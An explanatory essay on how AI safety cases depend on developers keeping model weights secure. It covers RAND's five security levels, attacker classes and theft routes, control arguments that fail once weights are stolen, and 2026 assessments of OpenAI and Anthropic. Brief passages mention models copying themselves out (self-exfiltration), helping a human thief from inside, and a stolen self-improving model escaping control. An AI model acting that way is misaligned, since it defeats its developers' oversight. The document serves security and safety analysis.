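# Safety arguments that assume frontier AI developers can keep their model weights secure

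## Model weights, safety arguments and the assumption that the developer keeps the weights

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. A frontier developer, meaning a company whose models are among the most capable yet built, commonly keeps the weights on servers it owns or rents and sells access to the model over the internet. Customers send in text and get text back, but never receive the weights. Much of the safety reasoning that developers publish depends on this arrangement. The developer tests the model, trains it to refuse certain requests, adds filters and monitoring, and concludes that the remaining risk is acceptable. Someone who stole the weights could run the same model without the filters or monitoring, and could train it to stop refusing.

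Such reasoning therefore assumes, whether or not the developer says so, that no one outside the developer's control has a usable copy of the weights. This can be called the custody assumption. It is open to real doubt, because assessments from December 2026 put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 on a five-level scale of weight security, which is below the level needed to keep out a capable state.

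### What the weights are and what else a thief needs

*Securing AI Model Weights*, published by the US research organisation RAND in 2024, uses "weights" for all the parameters that a model learns in training. Training starts from an architecture, the structure of the model before it has learned anything, and adjusts the parameters until the model performs well on a very large body of data. Training accounts for most of the expense of producing a model. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. These figures are dated but show the order of magnitude for that generation.

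Training a frontier model produces a file of weights. *Certified Safe* (2024), a paper on how governments might license frontier AI, points out that gaining access to the weights is "functionally equivalent to having trained the model oneself", without the expense. A copy of the file is the working system, with whatever abilities the training produced. RAND, citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral, pointed to one or perhaps two occasions on which a model near the frontier of its day had leaked permanently.

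RAND names only two other things that a thief needs. One is computing power for inference, which means running a trained model. In 2024, RAND estimated that inference cost less than $0.005 per thousand tokens (words or parts of words). A thousand tokens is about 750 words, so a million words would have cost under seven dollars. The other is the model's architecture. It is much less information than the weights, many more employees need to know it, and a thief may be able to infer it from the structure of the stolen file.

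A thief also needs software that loads the weights and divides the work among many chips, and engineers who can keep that software running. A lone criminal with a stolen hard drive might fail at this stage, but a government or a large technology company would not, because it already employs such people or can hire them. This is why the custody assumption is about a *usable* copy. It also matters a great deal which thieves a developer has in mind, because the attackers who are hardest to keep out face the smallest obstacles after the theft.

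Some features of weights make them easier to defend. Frontier models take up terabytes of storage, so moving a copy out takes time and leaves traces. A developer can also keep all copies in a few guarded places. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, contrast this with the research know-how behind a model, which is spread across code, documents, conversations and employees' memories. They add that whoever gets the weights may also learn some of the methods used to produce them. Public access makes defense harder, because a developer cannot fully isolate a model that customers expect to be available online at all times.

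The file contains the model's abilities and its trained habits, such as declining to help with weapons, but not the filters, account checks and monitoring that the developer runs alongside it. A developer may decide who can use a model based on these outer safeguards. According to a security blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the general public because it has broader blocking filters, and kept Mythos 5 for invited organisations. Because the weights are the same, a thief who copied Fable 5's weights would also have the model that Anthropic kept for those organisations.

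A model's trained safety behaviour is stored in its weights, so a copy of the weights keeps it, but whoever holds the copy can remove it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that an adversary with the weights could strip the safeguards and distribute an unconstrained version at scale. A survey of experiments in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) supports this warning, finding that the safety behaviour developers add by further training is shallow and that anyone with the weights can reverse it cheaply.

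### Safety arguments and safety cases

A safety argument is reasoning from evidence to the claim that a given AI system poses acceptably low risk. A safety case is a written, structured safety argument, a format that comes from older industries. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes its definition from a UK Ministry of Defence standard, under which a safety case must show that a system is "safe for a given application in a given environment". A developer's guarded servers are part of the environment in which it tested and approved the model, so a stolen copy running on a thief's servers is in a different environment.

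*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes what a safety case for advanced AI could look like. The developer describes the system and its setting, lists the outcomes that must not happen, and argues that the probability of any of them during a fixed period of deployment is below some threshold, for instance 0.1%. One step is to justify the "deployment assumptions", which are claims that do not depend on how the AI behaves. The paper's first example is that the weights are secure from human actors.

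The same paper sorts the arguments themselves into four families, which much later work has adopted:

- An inability argument holds that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power.
- A control argument holds that the system might cause one if left unrestrained, but that the measures around it, such as monitoring or isolation, prevent this.
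- A trustworthiness argument holds that the system could do great harm but will not, because it reliably behaves as its developers intend.
- A deference argument holds that the system is safe because AI advisers at least as credible as human experts judge it to be.

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down this list as systems grow more powerful. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) takes a similar view, on the grounds that inability and control arguments both need the system's capabilities to stay under some ceiling that sufficiently advanced systems will eventually exceed.

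### Where the custody assumption enters

Most arguments that a closed frontier model is safe share a pattern. Let S be the AI system and M the measures under which the developer runs it: refusals, filters, monitoring, and limits on what the system can access.

1. Evidence shows that S, run under M, is acceptably safe.
2. Every usable copy of S runs under M.
3. No one has altered any copy.

Therefore the risk from S is low.

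Developers use tests and evaluations to support premise 1. The other two premises seem too obvious to need support as long as the developer has the only copies, because it then decides where each copy runs and can check that each is unchanged. But premise 2 becomes false as soon as a thief runs a stolen copy, since the thief has no access to the developer's monitoring and no reason to rebuild it. Premise 3 then depends on the thief, who may leave the copy unchanged or may spend a little money to remove any safeguards that get in the way.

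*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) states openly that control arguments depend on the control measures operating at all times, and that a major way for this to fail is for someone to steal the weights and redeploy the system without those measures. The paper concludes that security has to match the interest of likely adversaries, including insiders and nation-states. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that thieves would not face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that push companies towards safe deployment.

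Premise 1 remains true throughout. The test results are still accurate, and the monitoring still works on the developer's own servers. But these facts no longer support a conclusion about the risk from S as a whole, so more testing of S under M cannot repair the argument.

### Stated, excluded or silent

The custody assumption turns up in published safety arguments in different forms, and a reader has to handle each one differently.

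A developer can state as a premise that its model weights will stay secure, and give evidence for it. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 argued that there was a very low risk of the model acting on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. A table in the report lists conditions that must hold for this reasoning to apply, including that ordinary security measures make it difficult to extract the weights. The table also gives findings that would undermine this condition, such as a model of similar capability proving able to extract the weights, or the discovery of further weaknesses in the controls. An appendix describes ten controls, so readers can see which measures the argument relies on, even if they doubt that these are enough. For example, access to weights requires a second employee's approval, and network limits slow any large transfer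 of data out of sensitive systems.

Another form is the scope exclusion, a statement that the argument or the security standard behind it does not cover certain attackers or events. The same appendix contains one. Anthropic designed its ASL-3 protections, the safeguards and security it has applied to its more capable models since May 2025, to stop most non-state attackers, including criminal groups and corporate spies. It excludes states that can, for instance, chain together previously unknown software flaws, and "sophisticated insiders", defined as those who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. It excludes them because, it says, defending against them would take more investment in security than it has yet achieved. The introduction also excludes any threat in which deliberate harm by humans is central. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a blog post, recounts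 that six months later Anthropic still excluded states and sophisticated insiders, and added that no frontier developer meets the bar of defending against them.

This is candid, and it is better than saying nothing. It also means that the document's assumption about keeping the weights varies with the attacker. Anthropic claims, with evidence, that it can keep them from a criminal gang, but it makes no such claim about a foreign intelligence service. A reader who quotes only the headline rating of "very low" will miss that difference.

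A safety case can also leave unstated its assumption that the developer will keep the weights secure. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety case for an imaginary developer whose AI assistant could help novices, people with little expertise and less than $30,000, cause large-scale harm. Hired testers measure how long it takes to get around the safeguards, and a mathematical model uses those times to estimate expected harm. The case depends on the claim that the safeguards will stay in place throughout the deployment. It supports this claim with the developer's own procedures and the judgement that no outsider seems "motivated and capable of removing safeguards".

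Stealing the weights is the most complete way for an outsider to remove safeguards, but the written case does not mention it. The gap is easy to miss because the case's claim is about safeguards during deployment. A stolen copy is not part of the developer's deployment, so the claim could remain true even if the copy answered every request from a novice. The paper is an illustration, however, and its subject is the protection of a service that people reach over the internet. A real developer that used it as a template could add the premise that the weights stay secure in one line, but would need evidence for it.

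### A test for dependence

An argument needs the custody assumption if its conclusion doesn't follow without that premise. A reader can test this by rereading the argument as if a well-funded group had a working copy of the weights.

Inability arguments are weakened least if the weights are stolen. In the standard version in Clymer and colleagues' taxonomy, testers identify what the system could be used for if it were unrestricted, or even openly published, then train it to perform those tasks and show that it still fails. This doesn't depend on the model staying on the developer's servers, but the conclusion still has conditions. A thief may have more computing power than the testers did, or may build better software around the model. The argument also covers changes to the system only during the planned period of deployment, while a thief keeps the copy permanently.

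Control arguments fail the test outright, because the measures they rely on are absent from the thief's machines. Whether trustworthiness arguments pass depends on what the thief does. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* describes such arguments as showing that a system behaves as intended under the deployment conditions that the safety case specifies. An unaltered copy might still behave well elsewhere, but once someone has retrained it, the evidence is about a model that the thief is no longer running. A deference argument covers only the question the AI advisers answered, so if they were asked about S under M, their verdict does not apply to S without M.

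If developers do move from inability arguments towards control and trustworthiness arguments as their models improve, they will give up the kind of argument that theft damages least just as the models become more worth stealing.

The test also has to use the conclusion exactly as the developer words it. Once the assumption is deleted, "our online service poses little risk" may still follow even if "this model poses little risk" does not. Anthropic's sabotage report limits its conclusion to harm that arises largely from the model's own actions, which excludes a state that steals the weights to attack its enemies. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, a short brief for people who want to work on the problem, describes a harder hypothetical case, in which a state or company steals a model able to improve itself, runs it without proper controls and loses control of the result. No one in this scenario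 intends the catastrophe, so it is difficult to set aside as deliberate human harm. Even the narrow conclusion therefore seems to depend to some degree on the developer keeping the weights.

### Theft and the events that resemble it

Weights can leave a developer, and a model's abilities can spread, without anyone stealing anything. These events affect the argument in their own ways.

Some developers publish their weights. *Securing AI from exfiltration* notes that most of the known frontier models from China are open-weight. A developer that plans an open release does not assume it will keep the weights secure, and can build its safety argument for a world in which anyone may run and alter the model. RAND excludes such models from its analysis because there is no value in guarding one copy of something that everyone can download. Theft is worse for a safety argument because it imposes the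 conditions of an open release on a model whose developer assumed it would stay closed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that stolen weights pose risks similar to those of open ones, "potentially without any of the mitigations", and that closed models are on average more capable.

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, which copies some of its abilities without taking its weights. The result is a new and usually less capable model, to which the original developer's evidence never applied. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful when it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and produces a real improvement in areas such as coding, offensive hacking or biology. The post also reports Anthropic's point that stealing the weights becomes comparatively more attractive as developers close off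 distillation and tighten checks on customers.

A developer can cut off stolen access to a model, but has no equivalent remedy for stolen weights. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's systems. The key gave them access to several models, including the restricted Claude Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. They got no weights, and Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning of it. It could do so only because the models were still running on machines under its control.

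A model might also copy itself out, which researchers call self-exfiltration. Anthropic treats this as a separate pathway in its sabotage report. This is sensible because the evidence is different, since whether a model would escape depends partly on what it is inclined to do. In their 2024 framework, Clymer and colleagues cover human theft in a separate claim, that "external actors will not steal model weights without meaningful assistance from AI systems". That claim depends only on the attackers' abilities and the developer's cybersecurity. Theft and self-exfiltration can overlap if a model helps a human thief from the inside.

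Finally, other companies may run authorised copies, as cloud providers do when they host a developer's model. All three premises can hold here, provided the host keeps the measures M in place and does not tamper with the weights. But each host adds machines and staff through which the weights could be stolen. Anthropic lists this among the reasons security gets harder over time, since new computing capacity comes online at providers with uneven security.

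### The precedent in safety engineering

Engineers who build trains, medical devices and industrial plants faced a version of this problem earlier. Their safety cases traditionally covered accidents, component failures and human error, while a separate profession with its own standards handled security. In *Security-Informed Safety*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013) argued that the two could no longer be kept separate, because a system that isn't secure isn't safe.

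To show what follows from this, they took a skeleton safety case for a simple device, such as a medical infusion pump, and asked how each claim in it would have to change if someone might attack the device on purpose. The top claim was only that the device delivers its service properly once in use. They found that a safety case needs to account for the system's environment, but that its writers often leave the environment "implicit or factored out". That is inadequate when the device might be attacked, because the writer then has to say who the attackers are, what resources they have, and what the case assumes about perimeter security outside its scope. The claim that the device will remain safe needs similar treatment, because attackers improve and protections weaken. They concluded that a substantial part of the finished safety case would have to deal with security explicitly.

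Bloomfield and colleagues also distinguish resilience to the threats a system was designed for from resilience to threats beyond that design. Their second group includes known threats that designers consider incredible or have "ignored for some reason". State attackers excluded from a safety argument's scope belong in this group, since the developer knows about them and has left them out because it cannot yet defend against them.

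The parallel is limited because an attacker who tampers with an infusion pump endangers the patients connected to it, and the hospital can take the pump out of service, whereas stolen weights continue to exist wherever the thief puts them. The 2013 paper comes closest to weight theft in a shorter passage on confidentiality, which notes that assets inside a system, such as its control algorithms, may be valuable enough to become targets. It suggests adding an explicit claim that the system protects such assets.

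The principle has since entered official guidance. *Security-informed safety*, a page from the UK's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), calls a safety case "incomplete and unconvincing" if it does not consider the impact of security.

When a safety case relies on security that another team assesses, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest matching each claim and its evidence to the organisation responsible, and marking the boundaries between organisations on the diagram of the case. At an AI developer, one group may write the argument about the model's behaviour, while a security team is responsible for the weights and a cloud company runs many of the machines. Each could do its own part well and still leave the assumption that the developer keeps the weights to someone else. On the suggested diagram, that assumption would have its own box, listing the attackers it covers, the evidence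 for it and the name of whoever vouches for it. Anthropic's box would currently contain no evidence covering theft by a state.

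## What RAND's five security levels mean

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) proposed a scale from SL1 to SL5 for how well a company guards its weights. The December 2026 assessments of OpenAI and Anthropic use this scale. Each level is defined by the class of attacker that a system at that level can likely stop, and comes with a benchmark, which is a list of measures that experts think would roughly achieve this. A safety argument that assumes certain attackers can't steal the weights depends on the company meeting the definition, but the company can only check itself against the benchmark.

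### How RAND built the scale

RAND's report draws on interviews with 32 people. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them as senior security staff. The others were government information security specialists, security industry experts, independent AI experts who had once worked at frontier developers, and two specialists in insider threats.

With their help, the authors sorted attackers into five classes and listed attack vectors, which are techniques that bring a thief closer to copying the weights. They included a vector if they found a real attack that had used it or if several experts vouched for attacks that had never become public. They also included some newer techniques, mostly specific to AI, that most of the experts who commented thought likely to emerge. The experts then estimated how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker. As a starting rule, the authors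 assigned a security measure to the lowest level whose attackers had more than a 20% chance of carrying out the attack that the measure guards against.

These estimates are judgements. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attack vectors, and RAND describes each score as a "center of mass" of opinion. The experts agreed much more closely about criminals and hobbyists than about states. Public records cannot settle the disagreement, because many of the national security experts said most of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

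### Five classes of attacker

RAND defines each class, or operational capacity (OC), by what an attacker can spend on a single operation.

| Class | People and time | Budget | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking tools |
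| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; an insider has far fewer resources but real access |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people with varied skills, a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, power to intercept communications |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the top such institutions | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

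Attackers in each class can do everything that those in the classes below can. The same state can fall into either OC4 or OC5, depending on how much it wants the weights. RAND put ransomware gangs and resentful researchers together in OC3 because guarding against either takes a similar level of investment, although the measures only partly overlap.

### Thirty-eight routes to the weights

The 38 vectors fall into nine categories. Each vector has a score from 1 to 5 for every class of attacker. A score of 1 means a single operation has up to a 20% chance of success, and each further point raises that range by 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80%. The table below gives one example from each category.

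| Category | Vectors | Example | Scores, OC1 to OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Using a software flaw unknown to its maker | 1, 2, 4, 5, 5 |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee (social engineering) | 3, 4, 5, 5, 5 |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | A backdoor planted in an encryption method | 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a less secure extra copy | 2, 2, 3, 5, 5 |
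| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Working out the weights from many queries | 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Reaching computers with no network connection | 1, 1, 2, 2, 4 |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Armed break-in | 1, 1, 1, 2, 4 |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Tampering with outside code that the developer uses | 1, 2, 4, 5, 5 |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing or persuading an employee | 1, 1, 4, 4, 5 |

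For these numbers, Nevo and colleagues assumed that the target was an average technology company with only SL1 security. They also counted an attack as a success if it brought the thief closer to the weights, even if several steps remained. A 5 therefore does not mean an 80% chance of losing the weights, and a better-guarded company should face lower odds. RAND also includes distillation among the AI-specific vectors, although distillation does not give the thief the weights.

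The scores are more useful for comparing attackers. The two lowest classes have a 5 for none of the 38 vectors, criminal syndicates and insiders (OC3) for two, standard state operations for nine, and top-priority state operations for twenty. Nine vectors have a score of 1 for every class up to OC3 and a higher score for at least one state class (RAND's text counts eight). They include armed break-ins, planting a job candidate, and reading secrets from a machine's electrical or acoustic emissions. A company that plans only for criminals has little reason to guard against any of these.

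### A software flaw and a bribed employee

A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker doesn't yet know about, so no update exists to fix it. The chance of finding and using one rises across the attacker classes, with scores of 1, 2, 4, 5 and 5. Prices partly explain the rise, since RAND (2024) found that zero-days sell for between $10,000 and $2.5 million. An amateur with $1,000 cannot buy one, and a lone professional would spend their whole budget on the cheapest one. A syndicate with $1 million can buy several or pay skilled people to look for them. A state can find its own and use them in many operations, so each use costs little.

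RAND treats access to zero-days in bulk as a separate vector, with scores of 1, 1, 2, 4 and 5. A state can use the law to get them. China, for example, requires people who discover undisclosed software flaws to tell the government before they tell the software's maker. An attacker with two zero-days might get through one barrier and be stuck at the next, while an attacker with fifty can also defeat the monitoring software and several further barriers. The benchmarks therefore require more independent layers of protection at each higher level.

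Bribery, by contrast, scores 1, 1, 4, 4 and 5, so its feasibility jumps once the attacker is an organised group and then barely changes. The attacker can lie about who it is and what it wants, so it doesn't have to find a traitor. For example, an employee who thinks AI is advancing too quickly might help someone who claims to be trying to slow it down.

A state has the patience to train agents and help them become strong candidates for sensitive jobs, an attack RAND scores at 1, 1, 1, 3 and 5. Many employers look for similar qualities, so the training can begin before the state has chosen a target. Under RAND's starting rule, measures against this attack belong at SL4 and above. A company at SL3 can therefore claim some protection against a disgruntled or bribed employee, but not against one whom a foreign intelligence service prepared for the job. Anthropic's ASL-3 covers even less because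 it excludes sophisticated insiders.

### The definitions, and what "thwart" promises

RAND defines the levels as follows:

- SL1 is a system that "can likely thwart amateur attempts" (OC1).
- SL2 can "likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts", meaning moderate-effort or untargeted attacks (OC2). It does not cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at this level.
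- SL3 "can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats" (OC3).
- SL4 "can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions" (OC4).
- SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of the top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions (OC5).

RAND makes weaker claims about protection against stronger attackers. SL4 covers only "most" standard state operations, and at SL5 RAND says only that someone could plausibly claim the system is protected. RAND doesn't give a percentage for "likely" or a time period for any level, so nobody can convert a level into a yearly probability of theft.

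The difference matters because attackers can try again. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year across all their targets. Suppose, for illustration, that a company's security stops 95% of such operations. Ten independent attempts would then have about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. The company could still truthfully say that it is likely to thwart most standard operations by states, but that claim is too weak to support a safety argument that depends on the weights staying secure for years.

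### What SL3, SL4 and SL5 require

Each level's benchmark includes all the measures from the levels below it. SL1 and SL2 consist mostly of ordinary good security practice, such as prompt software updates, hardware security keys and encrypted storage.

At SL3 a company keeps the weights in a few central places, on machines that it does not share with less secure uses. Staff can work with the weights only through software that makes copying hard. One option is a fixed service that accepts text and returns text. Another lets researchers run any code they like but limits how much data can leave the server, for instance to less than 1% of the size of the weights per year. RAND suggests giving no more than 100 people this output-limited access and letting no more than 20 make copies. The benchmark also includes:

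- approval by at least two people for changes to sensitive code;
- background checks for all employees, and repeated screening of those with access to the weights;
- attacks by an elite outside team that has employee credentials and can read the code;
- two independent security layers, each of which should hold even if the other fails completely.

For a one-terabyte model, limiting outgoing data to 1% of the model's size per year lets out 10 gigabytes a year, so a full copy would take a century to steal. But a compressed copy or part of the model might be enough for a thief. RAND advises companies to assume that the useful size is at least ten times smaller than the full model, in which case 10 gigabytes would be at least a tenth of what the thief needs.

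RAND's urgent recommendations include storing weights centrally, giving fewer people access to them, hardening interfaces, setting up insider threat programmes and commissioning outside testing. RAND thought a company could carry out most of them within about a year if it made them a priority. SL3 would make some researchers' work harder, because it forbids the full access to weights that many popular tools for debugging models or studying their inner workings need.

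At SL4 a company builds its most critical protections into hardware instead of relying on software. Cables with limited bandwidth cap how much data can leave the place where the weights are stored, for instance at 5% of the weights' size per year across all connections. Simple chips that cannot run arbitrary code handle every link to the outside. The processor decrypts the weights only inside a protected area, a technique known as confidential computing. The company maintains four independent security layers and employs about 100 security staff. It bans phones near the system and screens people with direct access the way the US military screens those who work with nuclear weapons.

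Only some of this was available in 2024. Experts overwhelmingly favoured confidential computing, but RAND thought it was not yet ready for production use. Existing versions for AI chips also did not protect against physical attacks. RAND suspected that standard cloud services could not meet the storage rules, though a specialised service might. Popular machine-learning software would probably fail the security review because it relies on so much third-party code.

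SL5 requires a company to keep the weights either on a completely isolated network, from which no more than 50 gigabytes of data may leave each month, or in a sealed device that can answer queries and carry out limited further training but cannot output the weights. Armed guards protect the site, nobody works on the system alone, and senior staff have personal protection. The company writes its own software or gets it from an extremely reliable source, such as the national security community. It must also have eight independent security layers and match the protection the US government requires for its most closely held secrets.

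The sealed device would let a company keep selling access to a model at SL5, since customers cannot reach an isolated network. Similar devices already protect cryptographic keys, but RAND knew of none for AI models, and many questions about how to build one remained unanswered.

### Whether anyone can reach SL5

RAND's chapter on the levels states that achieving SL5 is "currently not possible" and that carrying out all the measures will probably require help from the national security community. The report's summary makes the narrower claim that companies cannot currently protect models that interact with the internet against the most capable attackers. It says that developing and deploying the critical measures "may take significant time (e.g., five years)".

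The work might take, for example, five years, which would be 2029 if counted from the report's publication in May 2024, and RAND doubted that companies would start it without being pushed. However, RAND deliberately left out measures that depend on novel research or might prove unworkable. The obstacles it describes are mostly engineering, cost and willingness.

Taking a model off the internet would make theft harder but wouldn't rule it out. RAND estimates that top-priority state operations have a 60–80% chance (a score of 4) of getting digital access to an isolated network. One expert told RAND that even classified government networks have about 300 unintended communications with the outside each year.

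### How to read a claim about a level

RAND describes the benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". *Securing AI Model Weights*, a web page from Irregular, the security company that co-author Dan Lahav runs, describes them as preliminary systems that "roughly achieve each level". Saying that a company is at SL3 is therefore a judgement, and RAND warns that such judgements are difficult and even controversial. A company might carry out every measure on the list and still be open to an unforeseen attack, or skip a measure and get the same protection in a different way.

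The link between security measures and the protection they provide is also weakest at the top of the scale. Experts largely agreed on the benchmarks for SL1 and SL2 but differed over details at SL3. For SL4 and SL5, some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. An argument that relies on SL4 to keep out states therefore depends on one of the levels experts agreed on least.

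A high level of security on most routes of attack doesn't make up for a low level on one. Better software security doesn't stop a bribed employee, or protect an old copy that a researcher left on a poorly guarded server. RAND considered five settings where a company has to protect a model: training, research, internal use, public access and installation at another organisation. If a thief can copy the same weights from any of them, the company is only as secure as the weakest. An assessor who looks only at the servers that handle customers' requests could therefore give the company too high a level.

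RAND leaves the choice of security level for a given model to whoever decides how dangerous the model is and whether similar abilities are already available elsewhere.

### What the scale leaves out

The levels cover only the theft of weights. A rival that learns how a developer trains its models can build its own, which matters most to arguments that rely on one company or country staying ahead. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the framework to what they call algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. They estimate that between 2012 and 2023 such improvements halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. Stealing these insights could save a competitor years of work.

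Their report defines five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, against the same five classes of attacker, and lists 44 attack vectors. An employee can give away an idea in conversation, but not a terabyte of weights. The experts they consulted thought that even amateurs had a good chance of exploiting human weaknesses, such as an employee who talks too freely at a conference. In the table for weights, by contrast, amateurs have little chance of succeeding through bribery or extortion.

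The main way to protect insights is to divide up information so that few people know the whole. ISL3 involves formal rules for classifying data and separating networks, which a normal company can probably manage. ISL4 and ISL5 also involve shielded facilities and limits on researchers' travel and communication, and some of the measures might be impossible without government help. The insight levels add to the weight levels, so protecting insights also requires suitable protection for the weights. But a company can choose different targets for each, such as SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights, so its weight level does not show how well it protects its insights.

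The 2024 scale also deals mainly with secret theft by foreign states. RAND notes that developers will find it much harder to protect their weights in countries whose intelligence services use state power against domestic organisations. Such a government may be able to order a company to hand over its weights instead of stealing them.

Finally, RAND measured attackers in people, time and money, which was reasonable when skilled hacking required skilled people. With AI systems that find software flaws and write the code to exploit them, a small group can now do work that once took a much larger one. Nevo and colleagues noted that language models were already automating targeted phishing. They marked seven vectors as likely to change very quickly, including social engineering and password cracking but not finding and exploiting zero-days. A developer that claims to have reached SL3 in late 2026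 should therefore say whether it can withstand only ten experienced criminals with $1 million, or the same ten with AI agents working for them.

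## How secure frontier developers are assessed to be

The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026, citing two people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3. SL3 is meant to stop criminal groups and insiders, but not states. Reuters, whose summary ran in The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, could not independently verify the report.

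### The December 2026 assessments

Brianna Rosen, one of two former US officials who spoke to the Financial Times by name, said OpenAI and Anthropic were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Rosen worked on the White House National Security Council and has studied both companies' security practices. She said this level was well below what a developer needs to defend itself against a highly capable state such as China. According to *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), Rosen thinks the companies would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and give fewer employees access to sensitive information. These changes could slow the development of new models, which helps to explain why companies in a race have not made them.

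Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who also led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency (NSA), saw a mismatch between what the companies say about the risks of their models and what they spend on security. She said they "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the assessments. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, the company said that RAND had made them without access to Anthropic's internal systems. Faisal does not report what other level, if any, Anthropic thinks it has reached.

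The objection has some merit. RAND's SL3 benchmark covers matters such as how many employees can copy the weights, how much data can leave a server in a year, and whether each of two layers of security would hold if the other failed. An outsider can learn something about these from published documents and from talking to staff, but cannot test them. RAND's assessors may therefore have missed protections that Anthropic keeps secret, or weaknesses such as a forgotten copy of the weights on a poorly guarded machine, so their estimate could be too low or too high.

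The uncertainty matters most for a safety argument about criminals and insiders, because protection against those attackers distinguishes SL3 from the level below. It matters much less for an argument about states, because a company would need to be at SL4 to claim that it could stop most standard state operations. Nobody quoted in the accounts of the report, including Anthropic, places either company at that level.

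### What Anthropic says about its own security

Anthropic, whose staff have access to its internal systems, has described its weight security twice in 2026. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) sorts possible attacks into six categories: compromised employee devices, supply chain attacks, physical attacks, compromised cloud infrastructure, attackers who extend the access they already have, and removal of data. The company says it has tried to align its security programme broadly with established standards and to extend them to cover risks specific to weights. It lists ten "notable" controls.

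| Control | What it does |
|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing data | Slow down any large transfer out of sensitive environments |
| Two-person approval | Requires a second employee to approve access to weights |
| Approved software only | Blocks unapproved programs on employees' devices |
| Hardware security keys | Make it harder to steal logins through fake web pages |
| Device authorisation | Lets only approved, company-managed devices log in to systems that hold weights |
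| Cloud storage restrictions | Stop anyone writing weights to storage outside the company's security perimeter |
| Short sessions | Make users of privileged cloud accounts log in again every hour |
| Network segmentation | Makes it harder to move from a less sensitive system to a more sensitive one |
| Central monitoring | Collects logs and searches them automatically for unusual activity |
| Approved network locations | Rejects sensitive operations from elsewhere, even with valid credentials |

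Several of these resemble measures in RAND's SL3 benchmark, but RAND attaches numbers to its measures and Anthropic mostly does not. Anthropic says that its limits on outgoing data make a large theft "more time-consuming and detectable". That would be true of a limit of 1% of the size of the weights per year, which is RAND's example, but also of 1% per day, which would let a thief copy all the weights in just over three months. Anthropic has a good reason to keep such numbers private, since they would help an attacker plan. Without them, readers can see what kinds of protection exist but not how strong each one is.

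The February report is more precise about the attackers whom ASL-3 does not cover. Anthropic excludes three groups:

- state-sponsored programmes that specifically target the company, for example with new combinations of attacks or by compromising an insider;
- a small number of non-state groups, about ten, that have the resources or backing of a state and can build new attacks from zero-days;
- sophisticated insiders, a term that depends on access to the weights and not on skill.

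The last exclusion matters most for placing Anthropic on RAND's scale. RAND's SL3 covers insiders who have real access, but Anthropic says ASL-3 covers only "unsophisticated insiders". A researcher who works with the weights every day falls outside ASL-3, however little they know about hacking. Even without the December assessments, a reader could conclude from this that Anthropic was just below SL3. Anthropic's actual protection against insiders may be better than ASL-3 requires, because two-person approval should hinder an employee acting alone.

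Anthropic's next *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, listed the same ten controls as the February report. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the company attached caveats to six of the controls but redacted the caveats and did not identify which controls they concerned. Between the two reports, Anthropic trained Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Mythos 5, which are far better at hacking than the models it had in February and therefore more attractive to steal. Anthropic may have strengthened each control since February, but the unchanged list does not show whether it did.

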